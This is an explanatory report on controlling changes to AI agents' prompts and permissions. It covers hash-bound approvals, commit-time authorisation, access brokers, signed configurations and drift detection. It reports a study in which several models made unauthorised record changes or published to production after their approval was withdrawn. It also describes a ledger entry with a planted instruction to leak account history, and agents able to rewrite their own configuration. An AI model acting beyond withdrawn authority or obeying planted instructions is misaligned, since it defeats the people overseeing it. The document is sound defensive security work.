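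*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a trade-off in using hashes to authorise agents that change as they work. Tying a grant to a hash of the agent's whole state detects every change but rejects many harmless ones. Tying it only to the list of tools avoids most of those rejections but misses changes elsewhere. Exact matching is easier to accept when a person is editing a configuration, because a needless rejection then means asking for another approval, whereas for a running agent it can interrupt a task. The broker would still do better to leave routine memory entries out of the hash, because if every remembered preference altered it, a busy agent would cancel pending approvals all day.

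### Two edits approved against the same version

The refund agent example, in which the shop and hashes are invented, shows how the rule works when two teams edit at once. On a Tuesday morning, version 12 is live. Payments wants to change "30 days" to "60 days", and marketing wants to add "Until 31 December, offer free delivery on the customer's next order."

| Time | Event | Live version |
| :- | :- | :- |
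| 09:30 | Payments requests its edit, based on version 12 | 12 (hash 8f2a…) |
| 09:45 | Marketing requests its edit, also based on version 12 | 12 (hash 8f2a…) |
| 10:30 | Legal approves marketing's edit | 12 (hash 8f2a…) |
| 11:00 | Support and a second payments employee approve payments' edit | 12 (hash 8f2a…) |
| 11:05 | Payments commits its edit | 13 (hash c41d…) |
| 11:10 | Marketing tries to commit, and the service refuses | 13 (hash c41d…) |
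| 11:20 | Marketing adds its sentence to version 13 and asks again | 13 (hash c41d…) |
| 11:40 | Legal approves the new diff, and marketing commits it | 14 (hash 5b90…) |

Marketing had a valid approval from the right team at 11:10, and nobody did anything wrong. However, the approval was tied to the hash 8f2a, which the live configuration no longer had.

Marketing had built its proposal from a copy of version 12, so its file still contained "30 days". If the service had saved that file, it would have undone payments' change five minutes after it went live, although no one had decided to do so. Programmers call this a lost update.

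Software could instead have merged the two edits, since they touch different sentences, but this would have produced a configuration that nobody had approved. Software also cannot determine whether two sentences in a prompt affect each other. Sending marketing's request back lets legal read the new sentence beside the new time limit.

Feature flags are switches that turn parts of an application on or off, and products for managing them treat conflicts in much the same way. LaunchDarkly's *Approvals* warns that a conflicting change to a flag will fail even if somebody has approved it. ConfigCat makes the team update an open request if the flag changes, and lets them compare the proposed and published versions. LaunchDarkly's warning mentions only flags, so a customer would need to test whether agent configurations behave the same way.

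The inconvenience grows with the time approvals take. Suppose other edits to the refund agent arrive at random, averaging two per eight-hour working day. If an approval takes an hour, the configuration will still be unchanged about 78% of the time. If it takes four hours, the figure falls to about 37%, and most requests will need a second approval.

An organisation can reduce these refusals by hashing the parts of a configuration separately, so that an edit to the log settings doesn't cancel an approval for the greeting. The difficulty is deciding which parts an approval depends on. Shajari points out that a small change to a configuration or a dependency can undermine an authorisation, even though a large change elsewhere may be irrelevant to it. For example, someone who approves a new refund limit in the shop's prompt is relying on the matching limit in the payments permission, so that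 approval should include both hashes.

### Commit-time authorisation

The same problem arises when an agent acts on an approval that has gone out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. At the moment when an action takes lasting effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification is complete if it meets these conditions:

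- **A live grant.** Nobody has withdrawn the approval, and it names this action.
- **Current premises.** The outside facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a file, still hold.
- **Finished dependencies.** Any earlier step that had to finish has finished.
- **An exact binding.** The action about to happen is the one the approval covers.
- **An eligible path.** Nobody has cancelled the task or branch of work that the action belongs to.

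A single justification has to satisfy all of these conditions. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket. Approval 3 covers a change to the ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the change at that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live. A program that checked separately for a live approval and for proof of the current version would take the approval from one record and the version from the other, and would make the change without a live approval for version 8.

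Santos-Grueiro looked for such failures in practice by collecting 17 security advisories from three agent products whose vendors had already fixed the faults. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since it was given. For instance, the person approving had seen only part of a command. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. The collection doesn't measure how common the faults are, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern a single product. A broker that checked only for outdated approvals would have missed the first 12 cases, which needed a closer match between what the person approved and what the software did.

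Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice when their authority changes. Five models worked through 18 invented tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The system prompt allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the record's owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the facts it was based on. The agent received no signal in some runs, a factual notice in others, and a tool for checking the status in others. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change, with no check in the service to stop it.

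| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the remaining runs, so its figures cover a selected group of tasks. Without a signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agents could not discover that an approval was gone. But in 14 of the 36 cases, an ordinary look at the record would have revealed that it was gone, and Sonnet still made the unauthorised change in nine of those. The status tool helped only the models that used it. In 34 of its 36 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the approval changed, while Sonnet did so in 12.

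When the service itself checked authority as it wrote the record, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, because the service applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to score the runs. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of the protected runs, the agent had a legitimate way to continue, such as reading the record again and renewing the request. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine.

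In a more realistic test, agents had to fix real historical bugs and publish the result, but the approval for production was withdrawn partway through. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed its tests in every run, so a team that looked only at test results would have counted all 12 as successes. When the service also checked the approval, no publication whose approval had been withdrawn went through. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents instead published to a staging area, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in their instructions.

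In a test with separate approval and ticket services, the program checked both just before the write, but not as part of it. It caught approvals withdrawn before the check but missed all those withdrawn between the check and the write.

In another test, which closely resembles the case of payments and marketing, all five models sent two changes together, both approved against version 7 of a ticket. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, applied the second change anyway in all five cases, but the service refused it every time when Santos-Grueiro's check was in place.

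### Which findings apply to configuration edits

Santos-Grueiro studied what agents do, and did not test people editing an agent's settings. The definition carries over almost unchanged, because its conditions concern a stored record and a write to that record, whoever makes it. Santos-Grueiro's own list of lasting effects includes deploying software and changing state that agents share. For an edit to the refund agent, the conditions would translate like this:

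| Condition | Equivalent for an edit to the refund agent |
| :- | :- |
| Live grant | An unexpired approval that nobody has withdrawn |
| Current premises | The hash of the version the approver saw, and of any setting elsewhere that the approval relied on |
| Finished dependencies | Passed tests on this exact proposed configuration |
| Exact binding | The hash of the proposed configuration |
| Eligible path | A request that is still open |

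The translation adds testing to the five-step rule. If marketing's edit passed its tests on version 12, those results are for a prompt that says "30 days", so the broker should run the tests again on the new proposal. The ban on combining justifications also applies, so a broker must not combine legal's approval from 10:30 with a version check that another request passed at 11:15.

The advisories are weaker evidence for configuration edits. One of the five outdated approvals involved a configuration entry that changed after a person had approved it, but the rest concern commands, files and similar actions. The advisories show that both kinds of mistake have occurred in shipped products and that a team building a configuration broker could make them too, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

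Little can be inferred about human editors from the results for the five models. An employee holding an outdated approval may remember a conversation with another team, or may simply apply the change, and nobody seems to have measured which is more likely. The results are more relevant when an agent prepares or commits the edit, for example when an engineer asks a coding agent to update the refund agent's prompt file. Instructing the coding agent to respect approvals would be poor protection, so the service that stores the configuration should check them. Notifying the requester whenever the underlying version changes would also take little effort, and it helped every model in the tests.

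In Santos-Grueiro's tests, when 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, exactly one succeeded each time and the other 15 had to start again. Internal teams rarely commit within the same second, so their refusals will come mostly from slow approvals. A more directly applicable result is that checking only the facts relevant to an action allowed nine harmless changes that a single version counter for the whole service would have blocked. This supports using separate hashes for separate parts of a configuration. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a complete operation, so speed is not an obstacle.

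Unlike a refund, a prompt edit continues to affect the agent's behaviour after it is made, and it stays in place even if the approval expires or is later withdrawn. Marketing's free delivery offer ends on 31 December, but the sentence advertising it will stay in the prompt until somebody deletes it, and a model that overlooks the date may keep making the offer in January. Legal cannot approve the exact deletion in advance, because nobody knows in November which version of the prompt will be live at the end of December.

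The shop could handle this with a standing policy that allows the broker to remove that one sentence from whatever version is live on 1 January. Santos-Grueiro's definition permits such standing rules, as long as the system derives a fresh approval for each exact change from the scope that people originally recorded. The broker would compute the two hashes that day, confirm that the diff deletes only that sentence, and commit the change.

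## How an access broker handles a change request

An access broker sends an employee's request to change an agent to the people authorised to decide on it. OpenAI and Microsoft have both described brokers that do this for other resources. This section illustrates the steps with one change to the hypothetical refund agent.

Suppose a support employee wants to raise the agent's refund limit from £100 to £250. The prompt states the limit and the payments permission enforces it, so both must change. Version 14 of the configuration is live. The 45 people who once had permanent write access can now only propose changes.

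### The catalogue and the request

The broker relies on a resource catalogue, a list of everything it protects, with an owner for each entry. The shop's catalogue might include these entries:

| Setting | Where the shop stores it | Owner | Who must approve a change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Refund limit, as an instruction | Prompt | Payments | Payments and platform |
| Refund limit, as a permission | Payments service | Payments | Payments and platform |
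| Maximum age of an order | Prompt | Payments | Payments and support |
| Daily refund alert | Monitoring settings | Payments | Payments and platform |
| Parcel-tracking tool | Tool list | Platform | Platform |

A gap in this list would weaken every later step. If the list omitted the payments permission, for example, the broker would control the sentence in the prompt, but anyone who administered the payments service could still change the real limit. The broker should therefore refuse changes to an unlisted setting until a team accepts ownership of it.

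The employee submits the complete proposed configuration, from which the broker works out the diff, and gives a reason:

> About ten customers a day ask for refunds between £100 and £250, averaging £160. The agent passes all these requests to us. We approve 94%, but customers wait two days.

This is much more useful than "improve customer experience" because an approver can estimate the cost. If the agent approved all ten requests, it would pay about 0.6 refunds a day that staff would have refused, or roughly £96. The cost could be higher, since more people may make weak claims once they learn that refunds are quick.

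### The policy

The broker then applies a policy like this one:

```
when someone requests a change:
    refuse unless the requester may propose changes to this agent
    refuse unless the request gives a reason
    refuse unless the diff starts from the live version
    refuse if the diff touches anything outside the catalogue
    refuse unless the automated tests pass

    approvers = one person from each team that the catalogue
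                names for the settings in the diff
                (tier 1 names no team, tier 2 one, tier 3 two)
    the requester never counts as an approver

    if an approver has not answered in 4 hours:
        ask a backup approver from the same team
    if approvals are incomplete after 2 working days:
        close the request

    when approvals are complete:
        issue a grant to the requester
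            for this exact diff, one use, expires in 30 minutes
```

The broker runs the automatic checks first so that nobody has to read a request it would refuse anyway. A change with no named approver then goes straight to the last step, so correcting a comma might take only as long as the tests take to run. The broker never treats a lack of response as approval, even for a medium-risk change.

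Software can easily detect a change to the payments permission, but it is harder for it to identify a new number in a paragraph of the prompt as the refund limit. The shop could store the limit once as a named value and have the broker copy it into both the prompt and the permission, which would also keep the two limits the same.

Anyone who can edit the policy can remove an approval from it, so the policy needs its own catalogue entry in the highest tier. The catalogue needs one too, because changing "payments and platform" to "marketing" there would have much the same effect.

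### Approval, grant and edit

The employee submits the request at 10:02 and the tests pass at 10:20. The broker notifies the payments and platform teams. The payments approver declines the request at 10:45.

Allowing the larger refunds would set off the daily alert on ordinary days, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The agent currently refunds about £900 a day, the larger refunds would add about £1,500, and the alert goes off at £2,000. The catalogue sent the request to someone who knew about the alert, which a support employee could hardly be expected to know.

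The employee adds a third change, which raises the alert threshold to £3,500, and resubmits the request at 11:10. The tests run again on the new proposal. Payments approves it at 11:50 and platform at 12:15. The broker issues a grant that lets the employee commit this exact diff once before 12:45.

At 12:20 the employee commits the change, and a service writes it to the three places. The service raises the alert threshold and the payments limit before it changes the prompt, because the payments service and the prompt are in separate systems and one write could fail while the other succeeds. If the service changed the prompt first and the payments service then failed to respond, the agent would promise refunds it could not pay. If the last write fails, the service restores the earlier settings. To lower a limit, it would change the prompt first.

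The grant allows only one use, so it ends at 12:20. If the employee had gone to lunch at 12:16 and come back an hour later, the grant would have expired at 12:45, and the employee would have had to ask again. In either case, the employee never has a login that can edit the prompt or the payments permission.

The service that writes the change does have such a login permanently, so the shop has moved standing access from 45 people to one program. The program applies the same rules every time, but an intruder who took it over could change everything in the catalogue. The shop should therefore guard it at least as carefully as an administrator's account.

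### The log entry

The broker stores the whole history as one record:

```
request         CR-0412
agent           refund-agent
requester       support-03
reason          Staff approve 94% of refunds from £100 to £250;
                customers wait two days
changes         prompt, refund limit:        £100 -> £250
                payments permission, limit:  £100 -> £250
                daily refund alert:          £2,000 -> £3,500
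policy          version 9
tests           run 2207, passed 11:30
first attempt   declined 10:45 by payments-02:
                "Would set off the daily alert"
approved        11:50 by payments-02
                12:15 by platform-05
grant           issued 12:15, one use, expires 12:45
committed       12:20 by support-03
result          version 14 (5b90...) -> version 15 (e27c...)
takes effect    conversations opened after 12:20
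```

The record includes the old and new values, which Claude Tag's log of channel managers' edits leaves out. It also includes the policy version, because someone investigating six months later will need to know which rules applied at the time. The declined attempt is worth keeping too, since it explains why a request about refunds also changed an alert.

The record is more useful if the agent logs the configuration version with each refund. An investigator who finds a doubtful £240 refund made under version 15 can then look up that version and see who proposed the refund limit, why, and who approved it.

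### When the change takes effect

The last line of the record raises the question of which limit applies to conversations already open at 12:20. If a customer started one at 12:10 and now asks for £180, the agent could follow the old limit until the conversation ends or switch to the new one immediately.

In August 2026, Cloudflare, a network and security company, published a design that never widens a running task's permissions. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, gives each kind of task a template listing the operations it needs. A template might let an accounting agent read three named tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the template, the person or schedule behind the task, the agent's service and the resource owners all allow. These permissions form the task's ceiling, and the agent's credential expires no later than the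 task. An approved change to the template applies only to future tasks. If running work needs more authority, it has to start again as a newly authorised task in a fresh environment.

Silverlock's example of an accounting agent shows why adding permissions halfway through a task is risky. The agent collects a report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers. Its permission ceiling also lets it open support cases with an outside vendor. When the protected report arrives, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk before giving it the report. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the system refuses. If somebody restored access to the support desk during the task, the planted instruction would still be in the model's context, and the agent might try again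 and succeed.

The rule adds little security to the refund limit, because a dishonest customer can open a new conversation at 12:21. It matters more if the shop lets the agent email any address. Without the rule, a conversation that had already read payment records and a stranger's message would gain a way to send those records out. Under Silverlock's rule, only new conversations could email any address, and the system could remove that ability before any payment data reached the agent.

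Under this rule, the payments service needs more than a single limit for the agent, because between 12:20 and the end of the last old conversation it has to enforce £100 for some conversations and £250 for others. Issuing each conversation its own credential, with the limit included, would make this possible. The order in which the prompt and permission are updated would also matter less, because each conversation would start with a matching pair.

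Silverlock applies the rule to permissions and says that a prompt should express what the organisation wants and never enforce a boundary. Extending the rule to prompt edits is an inference, but a sensible one, because an agent whose prompt changed during a conversation might refuse a customer £180 at 12:19 and offer it at 12:21. That would be confusing, even if the customer preferred the second answer.

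The same article describes how a system can use evidence from past tasks to propose changes to a template. The system can propose removing a permission that goes unused across many successful runs. If tasks repeatedly fail because the system denies an operation, it can propose adding that operation, provided that the task's definition and the resource's owner support it. A person decides whether to accept each proposal. Silverlock warns that repeated denials prove little, because an attacker can keep trying a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. In the refund agent's case, ten requests a day for larger refunds might come from honest customers or from fraudsters, so the staff's 94% approval rate is better evidence for a higher limit than the number of requests.

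Silverlock calls this a reference architecture, a general design for others to build from, and reports no results from a company running it. Existing standards cover only some of its parts. The article also says that nobody can yet confidently build the whole design for an agent that serves several people with different permissions at once. The refund agent avoids most of that problem because it deals with one customer at a time.

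Products differ on when changes take effect. In July 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* stated that a thread keeps the connections, skills and plugins it started with, and that an administrator's changes never affect a running thread. According to other Anthropic documentation, people can use a newly added connector in an existing thread by asking for it by name, so the beta product may have changed. Auxilia, a smaller product for running agents with connected tools, applies changed tool settings from the next message. A company should test the product it uses before telling approvers when a change will take effect.

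Reductions need different treatment. If the shop found that the agent was overpaying and lowered the limit to £50, it would want the new limit to apply everywhere immediately. Under Silverlock's design, a running task keeps its old limit even when the change is a reduction. That is tolerable for the accounting task, which lasts at most ten minutes, but less so for a customer conversation that stays open all weekend. The shop could set a maximum length for conversations, or stop the open ones whenever it lowered a limit.

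Claude Tag does something similar when an outside guest joins a channel under its "Channel only" setting. According to Anthropic, an ongoing conversation loses its wider access, and the next message from a member restarts it with only what the channel itself provides. However, if an administrator deletes a bundle of credentials, running sessions may keep a revoked credential for a short period.

### OpenAI's Access Manager

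OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal broker with many of these features. It handles requests for access to the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains models. Researchers need wide access to those computers to work quickly, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could use the same access to copy unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which OpenAI especially wants to protect.

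AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in a policy, which can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person. Unless somebody renews it, a grant for a sensitive resource expires after a set period and the person returns to an unprivileged level. OpenAI says these controls reduce the risks from unauthorised internal access and compromised employee accounts. It gives no durations and doesn't explain whether renewal requires the same approvals as the original request. The renewal process matters because a grant that people renew automatically every month works much like standing access.

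The service also uses a language model to help people request narrower access. When an employee searches for a resource, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it built the feature, suggests roles that would give access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer people towards specific roles because they otherwise tend to rely on broad ones. The model could suggest the wrong role, so the employee checks the suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the policy requires multi-party approval. A similar feature at the invented shop could suggest "edit the greeting" to a marketing writer who asked for "agent editor".

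AccessManager controls who can reach a resource. The same OpenAI document describes a separate control on content. Several people must approve code before it is merged into the branch that the company deploys. OpenAI also stores its infrastructure settings as code. If a company stored an agent's prompt as code, changes to the prompt could go through the same kind of review.

A 2026 job notice for OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes the company's plans for the service, now written "Access Manager". The person hired will extend it to agents as well as people, making routine access automatic and sensitive access temporary and accountable. They will build a catalogue of resources so that decisions can take account of each resource's owner, sensitivity, environment and use. They will also "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access", which suggests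 that some broad standing privilege remains. For agents, the plan is to limit permissions to particular actions, record who did what and use no shared credentials.

These are aims for a new manager, so the notice is weak evidence about what exists today. OpenAI doesn't say in either document that Access Manager governs edits to agents' prompts, though it may well control those edits through this service or another one. The 2024 post covers access to research systems, and the parts of the notice about agents cover what agents can do.

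### Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is a commercial broker with much fuller documentation. According to Microsoft, an eligible person activates a role by choosing it from a list, completing any extra identity check, giving a reason and choosing a duration within the administrator's maximum. If the role requires approval, the request goes to the people or groups named in the role's settings, who can approve or reject requests one at a time or in bulk.

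Microsoft's training exercise *Lab 26* advises people to activate a role only for as long as they need it. Someone with an hour and a half of work should request two hours, and someone who can't begin until after three o'clock can choose a later start time. The exercise also shows that administrators can restrict certain roles to one application or one service principal, the account an application uses.

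In PIM, the same settings apply to everybody assigned to a given Entra role, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* explains that roles for resources in Azure, its cloud service, have separate settings for each combination of role and resource. A company that ran its agent in Azure could therefore let engineers activate an editing role on a test copy without approval, but require approval for the same role on the live agent.

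In Entra, changing those settings requires at least the Privileged Role Administrator role. In Azure, it requires the Owner or User Access Administrator role on the resource. People with these roles can change the rules for everybody else, so the settings need guarding, just as the shop's policy does.

An organisation can buy PIM and still configure it weakly. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026), by the security assessment company Compass Security, covers these weak configurations. It lists approval, an extra identity check, a written justification and notifications among the features an organisation can use when somebody activates a role. A company that left all of these off would have temporary access with very little authorisation.

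PIM can cover the administration of an agent if the right to edit the agent comes from an Entra role, an Azure role or membership of a group. Group membership is probably the most widely useful of these. With Microsoft's PIM for Groups, a person is eligible to join a group and activates membership when they need it, so any product that takes its administrators from such a group could have temporary administrators.

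Claude Tag may be one such product. On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic lets a company manage members' access levels through its own identity provider, the system that holds employees' accounts. A channel manager's powers work only at the "Custom roles" level, and a company can map a group to that level. If that group came from Entra, PIM could limit membership to two hours. This is an inference from two sets of documentation, and a company would have to test it. Access would begin and end only when the two systems synchronised, so a two-hour grant could last longer. Owners of the company's Claude account would also keep their permanent rights.

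Administrators can use Microsoft's PIM to make users, groups and agent identities eligible for a role. The role controls what an agent may administer but does not protect the agent's own prompt.

To raise the refund limit through PIM, the support employee at the invented shop would request a role and give a reason and a duration. The approver could decide whether this person should edit the agent for an hour, but would not see a diff, and nothing would prompt them to notice the daily alert. The shop would still need a tool for reviewing the change itself.

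### Approvals built into agent products

Some products for building agents do a small part of what a broker does. By default in Runbear, anyone who can configure an agent can connect a tool to it (*Tool approvals*, updated August 2026). If an organisation turns on tool approvals, the agent cannot call a newly connected tool until an administrator approves it. Runbear is releasing the feature to one organisation at a time.

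This control applies before a change to an agent's configuration takes effect. It covers only newly connected tools, so an employee with permanent editing rights keeps those rights. The table compares it with the two broader brokers.

| Broker | Who can ask | Who decides | When access ends | Agent settings covered |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Microsoft PIM | People whom an administrator has made eligible | The role's approvers, if it requires approval | After the chosen time, up to the role's maximum | Those that a role or group gives people the right to edit |
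| OpenAI AccessManager | Researchers and developers | Approvers set by policy, and several people for model weights | After a set period for sensitive resources, unless renewed | None mentioned |
| Runbear tool approvals | Anyone who can configure the agent | An administrator | Not applicable, because the approval is for a tool | Newly connected tools |

No organisation appears to have published a first-hand account of a broker that guards both the prompt and the permissions of its agents. Research has concentrated instead on the moment when an agent calls a tool, which is where *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, places just-in-time authorisation. The review describes the organisation that configures the agent as a source of policy and credentials, which is a separate matter from how that organisation decides which employees may change the configuration.

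The just-in-time credential grants that Anthropic plans for Claude Tag belong to the same stage, since they would let a user approve one sensitive action. They do not seem to have shipped under that name, but a related feature has. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* explains that when a task in a channel needs somebody's own calendar or email, Claude asks that person for permission. The person can allow it, allow it but review every result before it appears in the channel, or refuse. If the person allows it, Claude uses that person's own access, and only for that person's requests.

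The permission covers a whole task, while each planned grant would cover a single action. A person can also save the answer for future tasks in every channel, and Claude then stops asking when that person tags it. The saved answer is standing access, although the person can change it later. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result that uses their connectors. None of these choices affects who may rewrite Claude's instructions for the channel.

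## Keeping every change on the authorised path

An access broker controls only the changes that have to pass through it. The broker's log records the refund agent's £250 limit and the two people who approved it. But a platform engineer who still had the password to the payments database could raise the limit to £500 without the change appearing in that log. In 2025, a change to the prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot similarly bypassed the company's review.

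To prevent this, an organisation needs an enforcement point, meaning a place where software refuses an unauthorised change, everywhere that somebody could write part of the configuration. For the invented shop, the list might look like this:

| Where someone could write | Example | Enforcement point |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Admin console | The settings page for the prompt | The console lets staff read settings but not save them |
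| API | A script that updates the agent's tools | The API rejects every credential except the deployment service's |
| Code repository | A prompt file | The repository refuses to merge a change that has no matching approval |
| Database | The row that holds the refund limit | The database gives staff accounts read-only access |
| Deployment pipeline (the automated steps that copy files to the live system) | A job that replaces the prompt file | The pipeline stops if the file's hash has no approval |
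| Shared baseline | Instructions that all the shop's agents inherit | The baseline's own store refuses the write until the owners of the affected agents approve |

When two places hold the same setting, the organisation also needs to know which one takes effect. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranks four ways Claude Code can receive a company's central settings. Settings from the admin console or a company gateway come first, then policies from device-management software, then files on the developer's machine, then a Windows registry entry that users can edit. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others, without a warning. Even if a company reviews every change to its device-management policy, an Owner can displace most of that policy by saving one unrelated setting in the console. A status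 command shows which source is in use and, in recent versions, which ones Claude Code skipped.

Some sessions never receive the console's settings. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code skips them if a developer points it at a different API address. An automated job that logs in with a key from a separate Anthropic account doesn't get them either. Anthropic calls these settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends device management for companies that need stronger enforcement.

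### Giving write access to one service

The most direct protection is to remove everyone's write access and give it to the broker or to a deployment service that acts on the broker's grants. An engineer who tries to edit the database then gets an error, whatever the reason. This prevents unauthorised changes instead of finding them later. The refused attempts are worth logging because they show who is trying to go around the process.

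Each store needs this protection separately. Database and cloud administrators can often restore their own write access, so the broker also needs to cover changes to those access rights.

The main drawback is the work of finding and removing old rights, including those of scripts that nobody has looked at for years. Every change also comes to depend on the deployment service, so nobody can make an ordinary edit while it is down. A simple test is to take one account from each of the shop's six teams and try to write to each of the six places in the table; all 36 attempts should fail.

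### Signing configurations

A signature protects an approved configuration as it passes through systems that other people may be able to edit. The broker uses a private key to sign each configuration it approves. The program that loads the agent has the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If somebody changes "30 days" to "300 days" in the stored file, the signature no longer matches and the program will not load the file. A hash stored beside the file would give much weaker protection, because an intruder who could edit the file could probably replace the hash too.

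*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, includes a similar check without the signature. Just before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, its fixed tools and the SHA-256 hash of its system prompt with the approved values. Any mismatch stops the run. The design exists only as a simulation in which one process both measures and checks these values, so a signature would add nothing there. A signature would be useful for the refund agent because its configuration passes through a repository, a pipeline and a database.

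The simulated check runs once, when a request first enters the system, but a program that accepts new settings while running would have to verify the signature at every reload. Anthropic states that Claude Code, for example, watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, without a restart.

An old configuration can also carry a valid signature. Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from £250 to £50 after a fraud. An intruder could put the £250 version back, and its signature would still be valid because the broker once approved it. The loading program therefore has to check the signature and also check with the broker that the version is current.

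Signing prevents the agent from loading a tampered file, but the tampering is detected only when the agent next tries to load it. A signature also doesn't catch mistakes that the approvers missed. Signing requires protecting the private key, since anyone who steals it can sign anything, and deciding what happens when the check cannot run. Claude Code, for example, normally continues with its last copy of the console's settings if it can't fetch them at startup, or with none if it has never had a copy. An administrator can require a fresh copy instead, but then developers cannot start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. For the refund agent, continuing with the last verified configuration for an hour or two is probably better than stopping all refunds.

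*Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced Anthropic's security guide for companies that run agents. "Zero trust" means verifying every request and assuming that an intruder is already inside. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), the guide recommends putting agent configurations through the same version control, review and signing as application code, because a tampered configuration can do as much damage as a flaw in the code and is often easier to exploit.

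Pomerium, which sells access-control software, sorts the advice into three levels, named from lowest to highest Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Foundation involves versioned configurations, and Enterprise, the level most organisations should aim for, involves signed ones. Advanced involves immutable infrastructure, in which nobody edits a running system and every change is made by building a replacement from approved files. Anthropic's announcement calls its levels Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, so "Advanced" may not mean the same thing in both.

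According to Pomerium, the guide favours automatic software updates wherever a company could tolerate an outage from a bad one, because waiting for manual approval gives attackers time. Signed updates from a trusted supplier should go straight through, and the system should reject unsigned changes. This advice seems to conflict with authorising each change, but a broker can accommodate it with a standing policy that approves security patches to the servers that run the agent. Approving new model versions automatically would be unwise, given how differently Anthropic's own incident-response agent behaved after an upgrade.

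### Detecting drift

Drift is a difference between the configuration people approved and the one that is running. *KYA* (2026), a proposed trust layer for agents, points out that monitoring normally tracks what an agent does, so it does not record a one-line edit to the agent's prompt. KYA's detector hashes 18 settings, including the prompt, tools, model and access level, and keeps a history of them. When a setting changes, the detector gives an operator the exact difference to review.

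How often the comparison runs makes a large difference. With an hourly check, somebody could raise the refund limit at 10:05, collect several refunds and restore the limit at 10:50, and the 11:00 comparison would find nothing. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends comparing the prompt's hash with the registered one every time the agent runs. A mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent until somebody reviews the change. If the comparison finishes before the model starts, it prevents the altered prompt from being used, much like a signature check. Otherwise it detects the change but does not undo refunds the agent has already paid.

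If any unapproved edit suspends the refund agent, anyone able to change a single comma could take it offline. The shop could instead have the broker restore the approved version and alert the owners, and suspend the agent only if the difference comes back. Either way, somebody should find out how the edit was made, because even a harmless one shows that there is a way around the broker.

KYA explicitly excludes changes in the behaviour of a vendor's model, in the systems the agent's tools connect to, and in the documents it retrieves. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory format for agents, records tools, autonomy, memory, approvals and logging in separate fields. In an experiment, comparing versions of this inventory caught every change in an agent's authority that the fields could represent. Such a comparison would miss a change to the refund agent's 30-day condition unless the shop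 stored that number in its own field.

A configuration can also match its approved version while people use the agent differently. KYA therefore records how much human involvement each run had and flags the agent if that differs from its declared setting. Suppose the shop's settings require a person to confirm unusual refunds, but a fault lets the agent proceed alone. The hashes would still match, and only the record of confirmations would show the problem.

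Keeping fewer copies makes drift less likely. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. The team once maintained two copies of the agents' instructions by hand, which diverged until one covered Docker and the other covered Apptainer, a different tool for packaging software. There is now one copy, and the platform's automated build fails if a second appears.

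### When the agent is the editor

An agent that can write files or call an administrative API may be able to change its own configuration. In Pegasus AI Studio, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but a write anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs the user's confirmation. Thareja and colleagues added this rule after trying the system, because an unconfirmed write to the agent's own configuration, or to a file that runs when a terminal opens, could alter the agent's permissions. Submitting a workflow always needs confirmation too, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

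The agents run under the user's own account, so they have no access that the user lacks, and it is reasonable for that user to confirm changes. But the refund agent is shared, so the support employee who asks it to raise its own limit shouldn't be able to confirm the change alone.

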